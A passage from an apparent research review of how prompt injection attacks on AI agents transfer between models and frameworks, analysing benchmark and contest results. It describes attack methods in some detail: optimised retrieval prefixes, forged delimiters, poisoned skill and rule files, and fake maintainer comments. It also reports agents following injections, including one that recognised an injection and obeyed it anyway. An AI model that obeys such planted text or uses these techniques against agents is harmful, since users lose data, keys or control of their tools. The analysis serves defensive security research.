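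Overall success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. Each rate includes attacks that had already broken that same model, which matters most for Opus. Its 2.5% rate represents about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus worked on it again, accounting for at least 22 of those successes. Without those 44 attacks, the rate falls to at most 1.7%.

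When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks, many failed even on the model they had first succeeded against. They report that reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time on the Claude and GPT models, about the same as on weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the rate for Opus is near 50%, the attacks first found to work on Opus succeeded about as often on the most resistant of the other models as on Opus itself, and more often on the least resistant.

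The contest's design probably made transfer look easier than it is, because participants could take a text that worked on one model and try it on the next. For example, a participant might break an easy model, find that the same text also breaks Opus, and submit it there. The text would then count as an Opus attack that transfers to the easy model, even though the participant developed it on the easy model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their transfer rates.

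*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break all the others. That is too strong for any single text, since the Opus attacks failed between 19% and 56% of the time on other models. It also leaves out the number of attempts needed. At the contest's success rates, one success took about 200 attempts on Opus and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who knows that the victim runs a weak model, and can test on it, has little reason to start with Opus, but starting there makes more sense when the attacker doesn't know which model will read the text.

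Attacks also transferred substantially among older models in an earlier Gray Swan contest. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a range of 15–50% for attacks that worked across models. The Decoder reports that one prompt succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models come from one company, so this example is little evidence about transfer between companies.

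### TRAP gives every model the same injections

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on one fixed set of injections, whereas each model in the Arena faced whatever its attackers wrote. The benchmark uses working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, with three ordinary tasks for each site, such as looking up the details of a calendar event. Combining these 18 tasks with 35 injection templates gives 630 pairs.

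Each injection replaces text that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the address of an event, with a message meant to persuade the agent to click a button or link. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks and lands on the attacker's site. A click is easier to score than a long attack, but it shows only that the agent left its task. The success rates don't measure how often the agent would go on to leak data.

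The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). GPT-5 clicked least often, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 43%. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 20%, GPT-OSS-120B in 27% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30%.

The transfer results look much like the Arena's. Of the pairs that succeeded on GPT-5, 88.8% also succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers can develop injections against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

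### One overlap gives both percentages

The gap between 88.8% and 26.0% looks like strong evidence that attacks transfer mainly from strong models to weak ones. But both percentages come from the same overlap. GPT-5 fell to 80 of the 630 pairs and DeepSeek-R1 to 273, and about 71 pairs broke both:

$$\frac{71}{80} = 88.8\% \qquad\qquad \frac{71}{273} = 26.0\%$$

Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of pairs that broke models $A$ and $B$, and $n_{AB}$ the number that broke both. The transfer rate from $A$ to $B$ is $n_{AB}/n_A$, and the rate from $B$ to $A$ is $n_{AB}/n_B$. When both models face the same injections, the transfer rate is higher from the model that fewer pairs broke, unless no pair broke both. The asymmetry therefore gives no information beyond the two models' attack success rates.

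A more useful question is whether the overlap is larger than chance would produce. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 43.3% of all pairs, so if its failures had nothing to do with GPT-5's, about 35 of GPT-5's 80 pairs would have broken it too. The actual number was 71. Dividing 88.8% by 43.3% gives a lift of about 2, meaning that a pair that broke GPT-5 was about twice as likely as an average pair to break DeepSeek-R1. With $N$ pairs in total, the formula is

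$$\text{lift} = \frac{n_{AB}/n_A}{n_B/N} = \frac{N\,n_{AB}}{n_A\,n_B}$$

The lift is the same in both directions. The table shows it for GPT-5 and each of the other five models.

| Other model | Pairs that broke it | Also broke GPT-5 | Transfer from GPT-5 | Transfer to GPT-5 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 88.8% | 26.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 78.8% | 32.8% | 2.6 |
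| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 81.2% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 90.0% | 56.2% | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 4.5 |

The overlaps and some of the counts are reconstructed from the published percentages. Including GPT-5's 80 successes, the counts add up to the 948 that Korgul and colleagues report.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same transfer rate from GPT-5 (90.0% and 88.8%), but the lift is 4.4 for Claude and 2.0 for DeepSeek. Far fewer pairs broke Claude overall, so the 72 it shares with GPT-5 are much less likely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek's lift would have been 2.3 even if all 80 pairs that broke GPT-5 had also broken DeepSeek, because so many pairs broke it overall.

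A high transfer rate out of a model is poor evidence that the model is robust, as Llama 4 Maverick shows. On average, 70% of the pairs that broke Llama also broke each of the other models, slightly more than for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Llama completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with Claude's 83%, so it may have clicked on few injections partly because it struggled to use the websites. When few attacks succeed against a model, its outgoing transfer rate is high whatever the reason.

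### How easy tasks produce lift

A lift above 1 may arise because some tasks are easier to attack than others on every model, so it doesn't show that two models share a weakness to particular wording.

Suppose a fifth of the pairs are easy. Model $A$ clicks on 60% of the easy pairs and none of the rest, so attacks on it succeed 12% of the time. Model $B$ clicks on 80% of the easy pairs and 5% of the rest, so attacks on it succeed 20% of the time. Within each group, the two models behave independently. The pairs that succeed on $A$ are all easy, so 80% of them also succeed on $B$. The lift is 80/20, or 4, even though nothing about the wording of an injection affects the two models in the same way.

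TRAP's results show this kind of clustering. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5, 113 of the 128 on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues alternated between buttons and links across tasks, so about half of the 630 pairs should have used buttons. On that assumption, GPT-5's lift with DeepSeek-R1 falls from 2.0 overall to about 1.5 among the button pairs, and its lift with Claude falls from 4.4 to about 2.5. Much of the apparent similarity between the models therefore arises because all of them were more likely to click buttons than links.

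The remaining lift could have a similar cause. Korgul and colleagues separately tested injections in four locations on the LinkedIn copy. Those in a profile's "About" section succeeded more than half the time, and those in a random post at most 4% of the time. A test for a shared weakness to wording would need to compare different templates on the same task, in the same place and with the same kind of button or link.

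The overlap formula doesn't apply to the Arena's matrix, which compares different sets of texts. The Opus row contains attacks that people got to work on Opus, and the Qwen row contains attacks they got to work on Qwen3 VL. It was mathematically possible for the Qwen attacks to work on Opus as often as the Opus attacks worked on Qwen, so the Arena's asymmetry is better evidence than TRAP's that attacks on strong models differ from attacks on weak ones.

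The Opus attacks could still transfer well largely because they came from easy scenarios. In the contest's two main waves, participants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and the Opus row could include attacks only from scenarios where they had broken it. If those scenarios were the easiest for every model, the attacks would transfer well even if their wording were unremarkable. The Qwen attacks came from a wider range of scenarios, probably including many in which nobody broke Opus.

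### Token strings from a small model

GCG's strings of word fragments transfer worst. Hofer and colleagues took strings developed on Qwen3-4B and reran them on seven other models, using 20 AgentDojo task pairs. They included only optimisation runs that had at least some success on Qwen3-4B, so the success rates below for that model are higher than GCG's usual ones.

| Target | Written for one task | Task-universal |
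|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept between a third and three quarters of their effect within the Qwen family but almost always failed outside it. The task-universal strings did worse than the single-task ones on the source model but better on all three larger Qwen models and on Gemini. Optimising over many tasks may make the search rely less on details specific to one situation, some of which may also be specific to one model.

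Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences between model families, not just differences in size, limit transfer. The Qwen results support the point about size, since the strings still worked about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. But all four models outside the family are commercial models from large AI companies, and at least three of them are known to be hard to attack. The experiment didn't include a model from another family that is easy to attack, so it can't separate the effect of a different family from that of better security training.

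GPT-5 is an especially uninformative target for measuring transfer. Even when TAP searched directly against GPT-5, it succeeded in under 5% of runs on the full set of 80 pairs. The transfer rate was lower, at under 2%, but there was little room for any attack to do well.

Hofer and colleagues also point out that they used a single source model. Optimising a string on several models at once might make it less dependent on any one of them.

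### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues report transfer results that include models released in the second half of 2026. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model against several OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it on models from other developers and on the newer GPT-6 Luna.

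The attacker model writes new text for each case after seeing the user's request, the surrounding content and the attacker's goal. The experiment therefore tests whether skill at attacking transfers, as PIMiner's strategy files did, rather than whether a fixed injection does. The cases come from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases covering shopping, everyday life and work on GitHub.

| Target | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten |
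|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (used in training) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 6.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

AgentDyn's standard fixed wording had a 0% success rate on all six new targets, and the attacker model almost never succeeded before training. An evaluator who tried only the fixed wording would have missed how vulnerable the targets were.

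The attacker's skill transferred less reliably between kinds of task. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker only on GitHub tasks. Within ten attempts, it succeeded against GPT-6 Luna in 80% of GitHub cases, 47% of everyday cases and 15% of shopping cases. It succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash in over 94% of cases in all three areas, so the drop depends on the target model as well as the task.

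As in the Arena, experience with a weak model helped little against a strong one. An attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini and then on GPT-5.6 Luna broke Luna within ten attempts in 1.4% of cases. Without the training on GPT-4o-mini, it broke Luna in 0% of cases.

Yin and colleagues included no Claude model among their targets, which leaves a large gap. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports July results from another benchmark, on which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Those results don't measure transfer, but they suggest that Yin and colleagues neither developed their attacker against the most resistant models on the market nor tested whether its attacks transfer to them.

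Other recent work finds that attacks transfer well when the attacker can place text where the agent looks for guidance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) studies poisoned skills. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads to help with a task. Attacks developed on DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 79–97% of the time on GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3. A simpler version never worked, because the models did not read the skill that contained the attack. Like the results for PackHallu's rule files, these rates are weak evidence about injections in an incoming email.

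The attack in *NameTrap* (October 2026) uses variable names, rather than planted instructions, to lead a coding agent to write insecure code. Across three coding agents and ten models, names developed on one model produced at least one vulnerable program on another in 171 of 261 pairings. In 68 pairings, the names worked better on the new model than on the source model. For example, names developed on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 10% of the time on that model and 85% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash. These are gross rates, so they presumably include insecure code that the models would have written anyway.

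### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

GCG strings may have failed because they exploit how a particular model processes particular tokens. Models in the same family usually share a tokeniser and much of their training, so a string could keep some of its effect within the family but lose it on other models.

The results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence for this. GCG strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded there less than 2% of the time, but readable attacks from the Arena's Qwen3 VL did no better, at 1%. The benchmarks differ, but attacks developed on a weak model seem to rarely work on Claude, whether or not they are readable. The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash are stronger evidence. That model clicked on 30% of TRAP's readable injections, so it is not especially hard to attack, yet the best success rate for GCG strings was 7.7%.

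However, optimised triggers sometimes transfer to other model families. *SEAL* (October 2026), a study of attacks planted through an agent's tools, used Qwen and Llama models as surrogates. Triggers that relied on structural patterns remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, while those that relied on contradictions transferred less well. The kind of trigger being optimised may therefore affect transfer more than the use of optimisation does.

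A different explanation is that robustness is nested, so whatever breaks a strong model also breaks weaker ones, which have additional flaws of their own. The TRAP results roughly fit this. Of the 80 pairs that broke GPT-5, 71 also broke DeepSeek-R1 and 72 broke Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only 59 broke Llama. Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, so some of the exceptions may be due to chance. *SEAL* reports that triggers transferred more easily from Qwen models to the more susceptible Llama models than the other way, and suggests that surrogates that are harder to break produce attacks that generalise better.

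Strict nesting would require the models to have a consistent order of vulnerability, and the Arena's models did not. Contest attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when all the models faced the same collection of attacks, the success rate was higher against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%), even though more of those attacks came from Gemini than from any other model. A model can be relatively strong against one kind of attack and weak against another. Part of the reason for the change in order is probably that Gemini was particularly weak in computer use, where contest attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time.

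Training an attacker on one version of a model can also make it more effective against the next. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and tested it on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection. The further training raised the attacker's success rate per attempt on version 1.3 from 6.7% to 45.4%. The two versions may share flaws that other models lack, or the attacker may have become better in general. Testing it on another company's model would help to settle which explanation is right.

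Dziemian and colleagues favour a broader explanation, in which attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions. They point to a template that worked, with minor changes, on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions shared weaknesses only as a possible cause. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on models from five other developers, which makes some common weakness more plausible, because neither a shared tokeniser nor copying between contestants can explain that result.

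But the Arena's main result could have a simpler explanation, which is that Opus fell only in easy scenarios. The contest data could help test this. In scenarios where both Opus and Qwen3 VL fell, one could compare how often the attacks that broke each model succeed on a third. If the Opus attacks still do much better, something about the attacks themselves helps them transfer. If the difference disappears, the scenarios were responsible for most of it.

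## Transfer from one agent framework to another

An injection can work on a model and still fail on an agent that runs the same model. The framework determines which documents the model reads, how those documents are labeled, which tools the model can call and whether a person must approve a call. An outside attacker sees little or none of this, so an injection meant for many agents has to work despite differences that the attacker can't test.

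It has to survive all of them at once, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{followed})$$

The email contest LLMail-Inject shows where attempts drop out. For its first phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many submissions got through each stage.

| Stage reached | Submissions | Share of previous stage |
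|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved into the model's input | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not flagged by a defence | 180,000 | 50% |
| Model called the mail tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct recipient | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

The stages aren't independent, since the wording that worked best on the model was also easier to detect. Of the 183,000 retrieved emails that a defence flagged, 34,000 (19%) led the model to call the mail tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. An attacker who tones down a text to pass one framework's filter therefore probably makes it less effective on frameworks that have no filter.

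### Whether the agent reads the text at all

An outside attacker should expect a much higher loss at retrieval than the contest's 2%, because two of the contest's four levels always included the attacker's email, and in the other two participants knew what the user would ask about. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested what happens when a planted text has to compete for a place in the search results.

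Many retrieval systems use an embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a vector so that texts on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. Given a question $q$, the system scores each document $D$ by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(q, D) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(D)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(D) \rVert}$$

and passes the highest-scoring few to the model. If the system returns five documents, a planted text gets in only when it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine document.

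The experiment used 11 public document collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, Chang and colleagues took 100 ordinary questions and planted one malicious text per question. A plain injection never reached the top five results in any collection. They then put a short prefix, optimised to match the question, in front of the same injection. With prefixes of 5 to 10 tokens, it reached the top five almost every time in seven collections. In the harder collections, the prefix had to be about 15 tokens long, and success rates then typically passed 80%.

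The attack's success depended on how much genuine material the collection had on the subject, with no visible effect from the collection's size. In the medical collection NFCorpus, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the average was 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. An agent is therefore more likely to retrieve a planted text when its documents contain little about the user's question.

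The attacker in this experiment knew the question but didn't see the documents, and could send texts to the embedding model and read the resulting vectors. The attack can work much less often if the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. In a test on financial questions, prefixes built for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reached the top five about 71% of the time on average across seven other embedding models, while prefixes built for those seven reached it only 20% of the time on OpenAI's. The published rates for individual pairings are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each pairing used few questions, but the difference is large.

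Retrieval is a serious barrier to text written without a particular question in mind, but a weak one when an attacker can guess both the question and the embedding model. Chang and colleagues report that, in a multi-agent system running GPT-4o, a single poisoned email led to the theft of SSH keys, which give access to other machines, in over 80% of trials. The user had only asked for a summary of emails on a common topic.

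The Arena and TRAP, like AgentDojo, leave this stage out of their success rates. Rule files avoid the problem because coding frameworks load them automatically.

### One model in several frameworks

Isolating the effect of the framework requires keeping the model and the attacks the same. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks for personal assistants. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant with access to its user's files, email and command line. Nanobot is a lighter framework with similar tools. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with restricted network and file access.

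The benchmark has 120 cases set in five kinds of workplace, such as a law office and a finance team. Each case places the attack in a skill file, an email that appears to come from a trusted colleague, or a web page. The attacker knows the general structure of the workspace and the user's task, which is more than most outsiders know. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the majority outcome.

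| Framework (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and framework together. They note that the most dangerous channel was skill files on OpenClaw but email on Nanobot.

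The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. OpenClaw's percentages are consistent with 40 cases per channel. Those for Nanobot and NemoClaw are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total. However, the paper's stated number of runs implies that every framework was tested on all 120 cases. With 72 cases, Nanobot's rate would be 35 out of 72, compared with 48 out of 120 for OpenClaw. If the two frameworks were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Email's lead over skill files on Nanobot would be only three cases.

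The mix of cases may also have differed, since 24 cases don't divide evenly among five workplaces. That could have affected the results, because attacks succeeded nearly twice as often in the software operations workplace as in the legal one.

The overall attack success rate was no lower with NemoClaw's sandbox than with plain OpenClaw, probably because many of the attacks get the agent to include a secret in a report or email draft that the user has asked for. The benchmark counts the attack as successful once the secret is in the draft, and the agent can write the draft without making a network connection that the sandbox forbids.

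The ranking of channels on OpenClaw is better established. On all five models tested there, skill files were the most dangerous channel and web pages the least. Attacks succeeded on average 75.5% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through email and 43.0% through web pages. An agent reads a skill file as a procedure to follow, whereas it often checks a web page against local files. An attacker who can get text into a skill file therefore depends less on the model, and probably less on the framework too.

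How much an agent trusts an email can depend on small details of the workspace. Wei and colleagues planted five secrets in each of eight cases and compared two versions of the workspace, keeping the malicious content the same. When the files referred to colleagues by name, and one name matched the sender of the malicious email, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 secrets. When the files used only job titles, it leaked 19. An attack that relies on a familiar sender may therefore be much less effective against an organisation whose staff the attacker can't name.

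*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no overall difference between two frameworks running the same model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The benchmark has 142 tasks in Android apps, with malicious text in places such as messages, web pages and calendar entries. One framework was a simple loop in which the model sees a screenshot and chooses the next action. The other was more elaborate, with components for planning, checking actions, recovering from errors and keeping notes.

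Attacks succeeded at least partly in 51.6% of 124 runs with the simple loop and 52.3% of 128 runs with the elaborate framework, excluding runs in which the agent never reached the malicious text. The agent fully carried out the attack in 59 runs with the simple loop and 57 with the elaborate framework. Chen and colleagues give only totals for this comparison, so the two frameworks could still differ in which tasks or channels are vulnerable.

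A much smaller change to the framework, a warning in the system prompt that content from apps is untrusted, had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues added it to the simple loop, the attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% on the same model and from 57.9% to 41.5% on Gemini 3 Flash. One drawback was that the agents got stuck more often. Runs in which Qwen resisted the attack but didn't finish the user's task rose from 2 to 20.

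Vulnerability can therefore differ more between two copies of the same framework with different system prompts than between two frameworks that look very different. The attacks in this test were not rewritten to get around the warning, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who expect one.

### Moving an attack to a framework it wasn't written for

The tests above measure how vulnerable one model is in each framework. In other experiments, researchers develop attacks against one framework and run them in another.

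Abdelnabi and colleagues took the emails that contest participants had written to attack an email assistant and gave them, unchanged, to a simple coding agent. This agent had a different system prompt and received the emails as a data file, which its user asked it to analyze for topics and patterns. On GPT-4o, the emails succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 58.0% in the email assistant.

The coding agent still had a mail-sending tool, described as a way to send alerts and test results. The experiment therefore changed the agent's role, the user's request and the data format, but kept a suitable tool available. Without that tool, the same emails could not have achieved their goal. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the attacks for other tools, 28.0% succeeded in uploading a file to the attacker's server and 45.0% in deleting calendar events. These results show that the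 strategies carry over to other goals, though the texts have to change.

The emails succeeded 22.8% of the time on GPT-5 with high reasoning and 47.0% of the time on GPT-5 mini, even though the framework correctly labeled them as tool messages and both models were trained to give tool results less authority than user messages. Neither model was tested without that label, so it's unclear how much the label helped.

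PackHallu, the attack through rule files, is a stricter test because its attacker searches for a working text on a surrogate and never queries the victim. By default, the surrogate is Qwen3-Coder-30B in OpenHands, an open-source coding framework. Running a full agent for every draft would take a lot of compute, so the attacker has a single model write out, in one pass, the reasoning and tool calls an agent might produce.

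Wang and colleagues use two success rates. The syntactic attack success rate (SASR) measures how often the code imports the malicious package, and the deployable rate (DASR) measures how often it also runs and triggers the package.

In one experiment, the model stayed the same and only the framework changed. The averages below come from the published SASR for each package.

| Framework (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | NumPy | Average of four other packages |
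|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (same as surrogate) | 81.8% | 96.6% |
| Pi Coding Agent | 90.6% | 97.1% |
| Cline | 42.7% | 83.3% |
| Kilo Code | 18.3% | 81.1% |
| Aider | 94.6% | 73.6% |
| OpenCode | 15.9% | 71.4% |

Outside NumPy, the attack kept about three quarters or more of its success rate in every framework. NumPy has a separate column because Wang and colleagues report two success rates for it with the same model in OpenHands, 81.8% in this comparison and 24.7% in their comparison of models. If the lower figure is right, the attack on NumPy lost little when it moved to Kilo Code and OpenCode, and the change of framework didn't cause the apparent collapse.

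Attack success rates didn't correspond to how well each framework performed on ordinary coding tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to system prompts and to how each framework arranges the rule file, the user's request and the rest of the input.

They then changed both framework and model. Across four victim agents, the average SASR was 74.81% and the average DASR 65.38%.

| Victim agent | SASR | DASR |
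|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| Cursor with automatic model choice | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.1% |

Cursor accounts for two of the four agents, so the average is weighted towards it. Claude Code was about half as vulnerable, but Wang and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 only in that framework, so the resistance could come from the model, the framework or both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash allows a cleaner comparison because they ran it in two frameworks. Its SASR was 97.5% in OpenHands and 82.6% in OpenCode, while its DASR fell much further, from 90% to 49%. In OpenCode, the agent still usually imported the malicious package, but the resulting code was much less likely to run and trigger it.

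A framework can stop an attack without anyone noticing it. In 33 of 87 NumPy tasks, Claude Code imported the malicious package, ran the code and got an error because the package wasn't installed. It then went back to NumPy instead of installing the package. It refused out of suspicion in only 16 tasks, and used NumPy without comment in another 11. The attack succeeded in the remaining 27. In three of those, the agent identified the text as an injection but followed it because it was in the rule file.

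The agent prevented twice as many attacks by routinely testing its code as by becoming suspicious. A framework that installs missing packages automatically would presumably lose the protection that testing provides.

PackHallu may transfer well partly because its goal needs no unusual tool, since any coding agent can write an import statement. The results from Wei and colleagues fit this pattern. On OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the cases that aimed for it, mostly through documents it was already writing, but it never forwarded credentials to an outsider or destroyed files. The model also matters, as GPT-5.1 did both in at least 60% of such cases. Still, an attack that alters work the user has already requested needs less from the framework than one that introduces a new action.

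### Early, late or buried in the middle

An outsider also can't control when the agent reads the injection, which may be at the start of a short task or after dozens of tool calls. The evidence on whether the timing matters is mixed.

LLMail-Inject's easiest-looking level gave the model two emails, with the attack last. The next level gave it ten, with the attack in the middle. Fewer teams succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in the two-email level. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed an average of 157 submissions there, compared with 49 in the ten-email level. The levels differ in both the number of emails and the position of the attack, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Some teams may also have learned on the two-email level and reused what worked in the next, which would inflate the two-email level's submission count.

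Attacks also succeeded more often in longer conversations in a small test by Wei and colleagues on eight finance cases. The success rate rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64 on Sonnet 4.6, and from 75.0% to 95.0% on GPT-5.1. They suggest that the agent becomes more willing to follow instructions in trusted sources as it learns how the team works. A simpler explanation is that a longer conversation gives the agent more chances to leak a secret. The last 16 turns of the full version all ask for documents in which the agent could include one, and a 10-turn version can't contain as many such requests.

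By contrast, PackHallu's SASR averaged 79.3% on tasks that ask for one new file but only 18.6% on 43 tasks that involve changes across an existing codebase. Wang and colleagues think the surrounding code weakened the planted text's effect. The text's position in the rule file mattered much less. SASR averaged 82.6% with the text at the beginning, 74.0% in the middle and 77.3% at the end.

These findings may be compatible, because more context can make an email look like normal business and also make a rule less prominent. But each experiment changed more than the depth of the injection. A test of depth alone would insert the same text after one, five and twenty tool calls while keeping the task and the number of chances to act constant.

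### False facts instead of orders

Most of the attacks so far give the agent an instruction, sometimes phrased as a routine request. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but corrupt the facts the agent uses to carry it out.

The data an agent reads is often structured. A mailbox result, for example, contains several messages, each with a sender field that the mail system fills in and a body that the sender writes. Delimiters such as quotation marks, brackets, tags and line breaks separate these parts. If the attacker's text imitates a delimiter, the model may read the rest of that text as a new field or a separate message, and so mistake the attacker's words for data recorded by the system.

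A language model infers structure from patterns in the text, whereas the parser in ordinary software reads structure by fixed rules and accepts only exact delimiters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* therefore calls the technique probabilistic delimiter injection. Earlier attacks needed exact delimiters, but this one often works with characters that a parser would treat as plain text. This fits the role-confusion experiments, in which writing style outweighed the actual role markers.

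A forged role marker depends on a particular model's chat template, and a framework can strip it out, as the LLMail-Inject organisers did. A rough imitation of the marker may work on several frameworks that format their data in similar ways, and a filter that looks for exact markers will probably miss it.

The Hacker News reports tests of the attack on six models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 31% to 43% on structured data and ranged from about a third to 100% on web page data. The researchers also built working attacks on commercial products. One used a GitHub comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer, so a coding assistant asked to apply the maintainer's fix would propose the attacker's command instead. Another inserted a record of a safety check the agent never ran.

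The attacker still needs some knowledge of the framework. According to The Hacker News, an attacker can find the format of an open-source or locally installed tool in its code, while a cloud service's format is harder to obtain. An attack can also depend on exact values, even when its punctuation doesn't have to be exact. One attack on browser agents used a product review to redirect a click to the "Buy Now" button, and the attacker needed the button's identifier to do this. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser number page elements in order, so the attacker could work out the identifier. The same attack failed on ChatGPT's Atlas browser, which uses random identifiers.

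In Chen and colleagues' Android tests, malicious text in tool responses was the least effective channel on every agent. They attribute this to the strict structure of those responses. Such structure can help a model ignore an instruction inside a field, but it seems to help less when an attacker uses forged delimiters to change where the model places the end of the field.

Three cases from Wei and colleagues also suggest that false claims can work when instructions fail. Each case used an alert on a similar web dashboard. Two of the alerts contained instructions to change a record. Sonnet 4.6 checked other sources and refused both times, although it repeated the false value in one of its warnings. The third alert contained only a false claim that two records didn't match, which Sonnet accepted and reported as a serious finding. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a false claim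 like this one requires no special tool and gives the agent no instruction to question.

### What an approval step can catch

An approval step could stop an injection that has passed every earlier layer, but the tests above give little evidence of how often it would. Wang and colleagues turned off manual confirmation in all the coding frameworks they tested. Chen and colleagues caution that frameworks with mandatory confirmation or strict tool permissions might behave differently from the two they compared.

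Whether a user approves an action depends on what the request shows them. Claude in Chrome asks for approval before it clicks, but The Hacker News reports that the request shows only that the agent wants to click an element, not which one or why. A user who expects the agent to open a review has no reason to refuse a click that actually places an order.

Coding assistants show the user more, including the command and the agent's reasoning. In the forged-maintainer attack, the developer still has to approve the command before it runs, so a careful developer could stop the attack by checking the comment on GitHub. The agent's explanation won't prompt that check, because it relies on the false author line and presents the command as an ordinary fix from a trusted colleague.

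## The generic phrasing that transfers

An attacker who doesn't know an agent's tools or current task can still guess what would make almost any agent act. Most agents, for example, follow instructions from whoever is in charge and carry out steps that their task seems to require. Wording that works on many agents usually presents the attacker's request as something like an order from the person in charge or a required step, and leaves the agent to find the right tool.

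Five such claims account for much of the wording that transfers in published tests. An attacker can argue for each one in ordinary prose, as a fraudster would with a person, or imitate the format in which the model normally receives that kind of information.

| What the model should believe | Argued in prose | Imitated in format |
|---|---|---|
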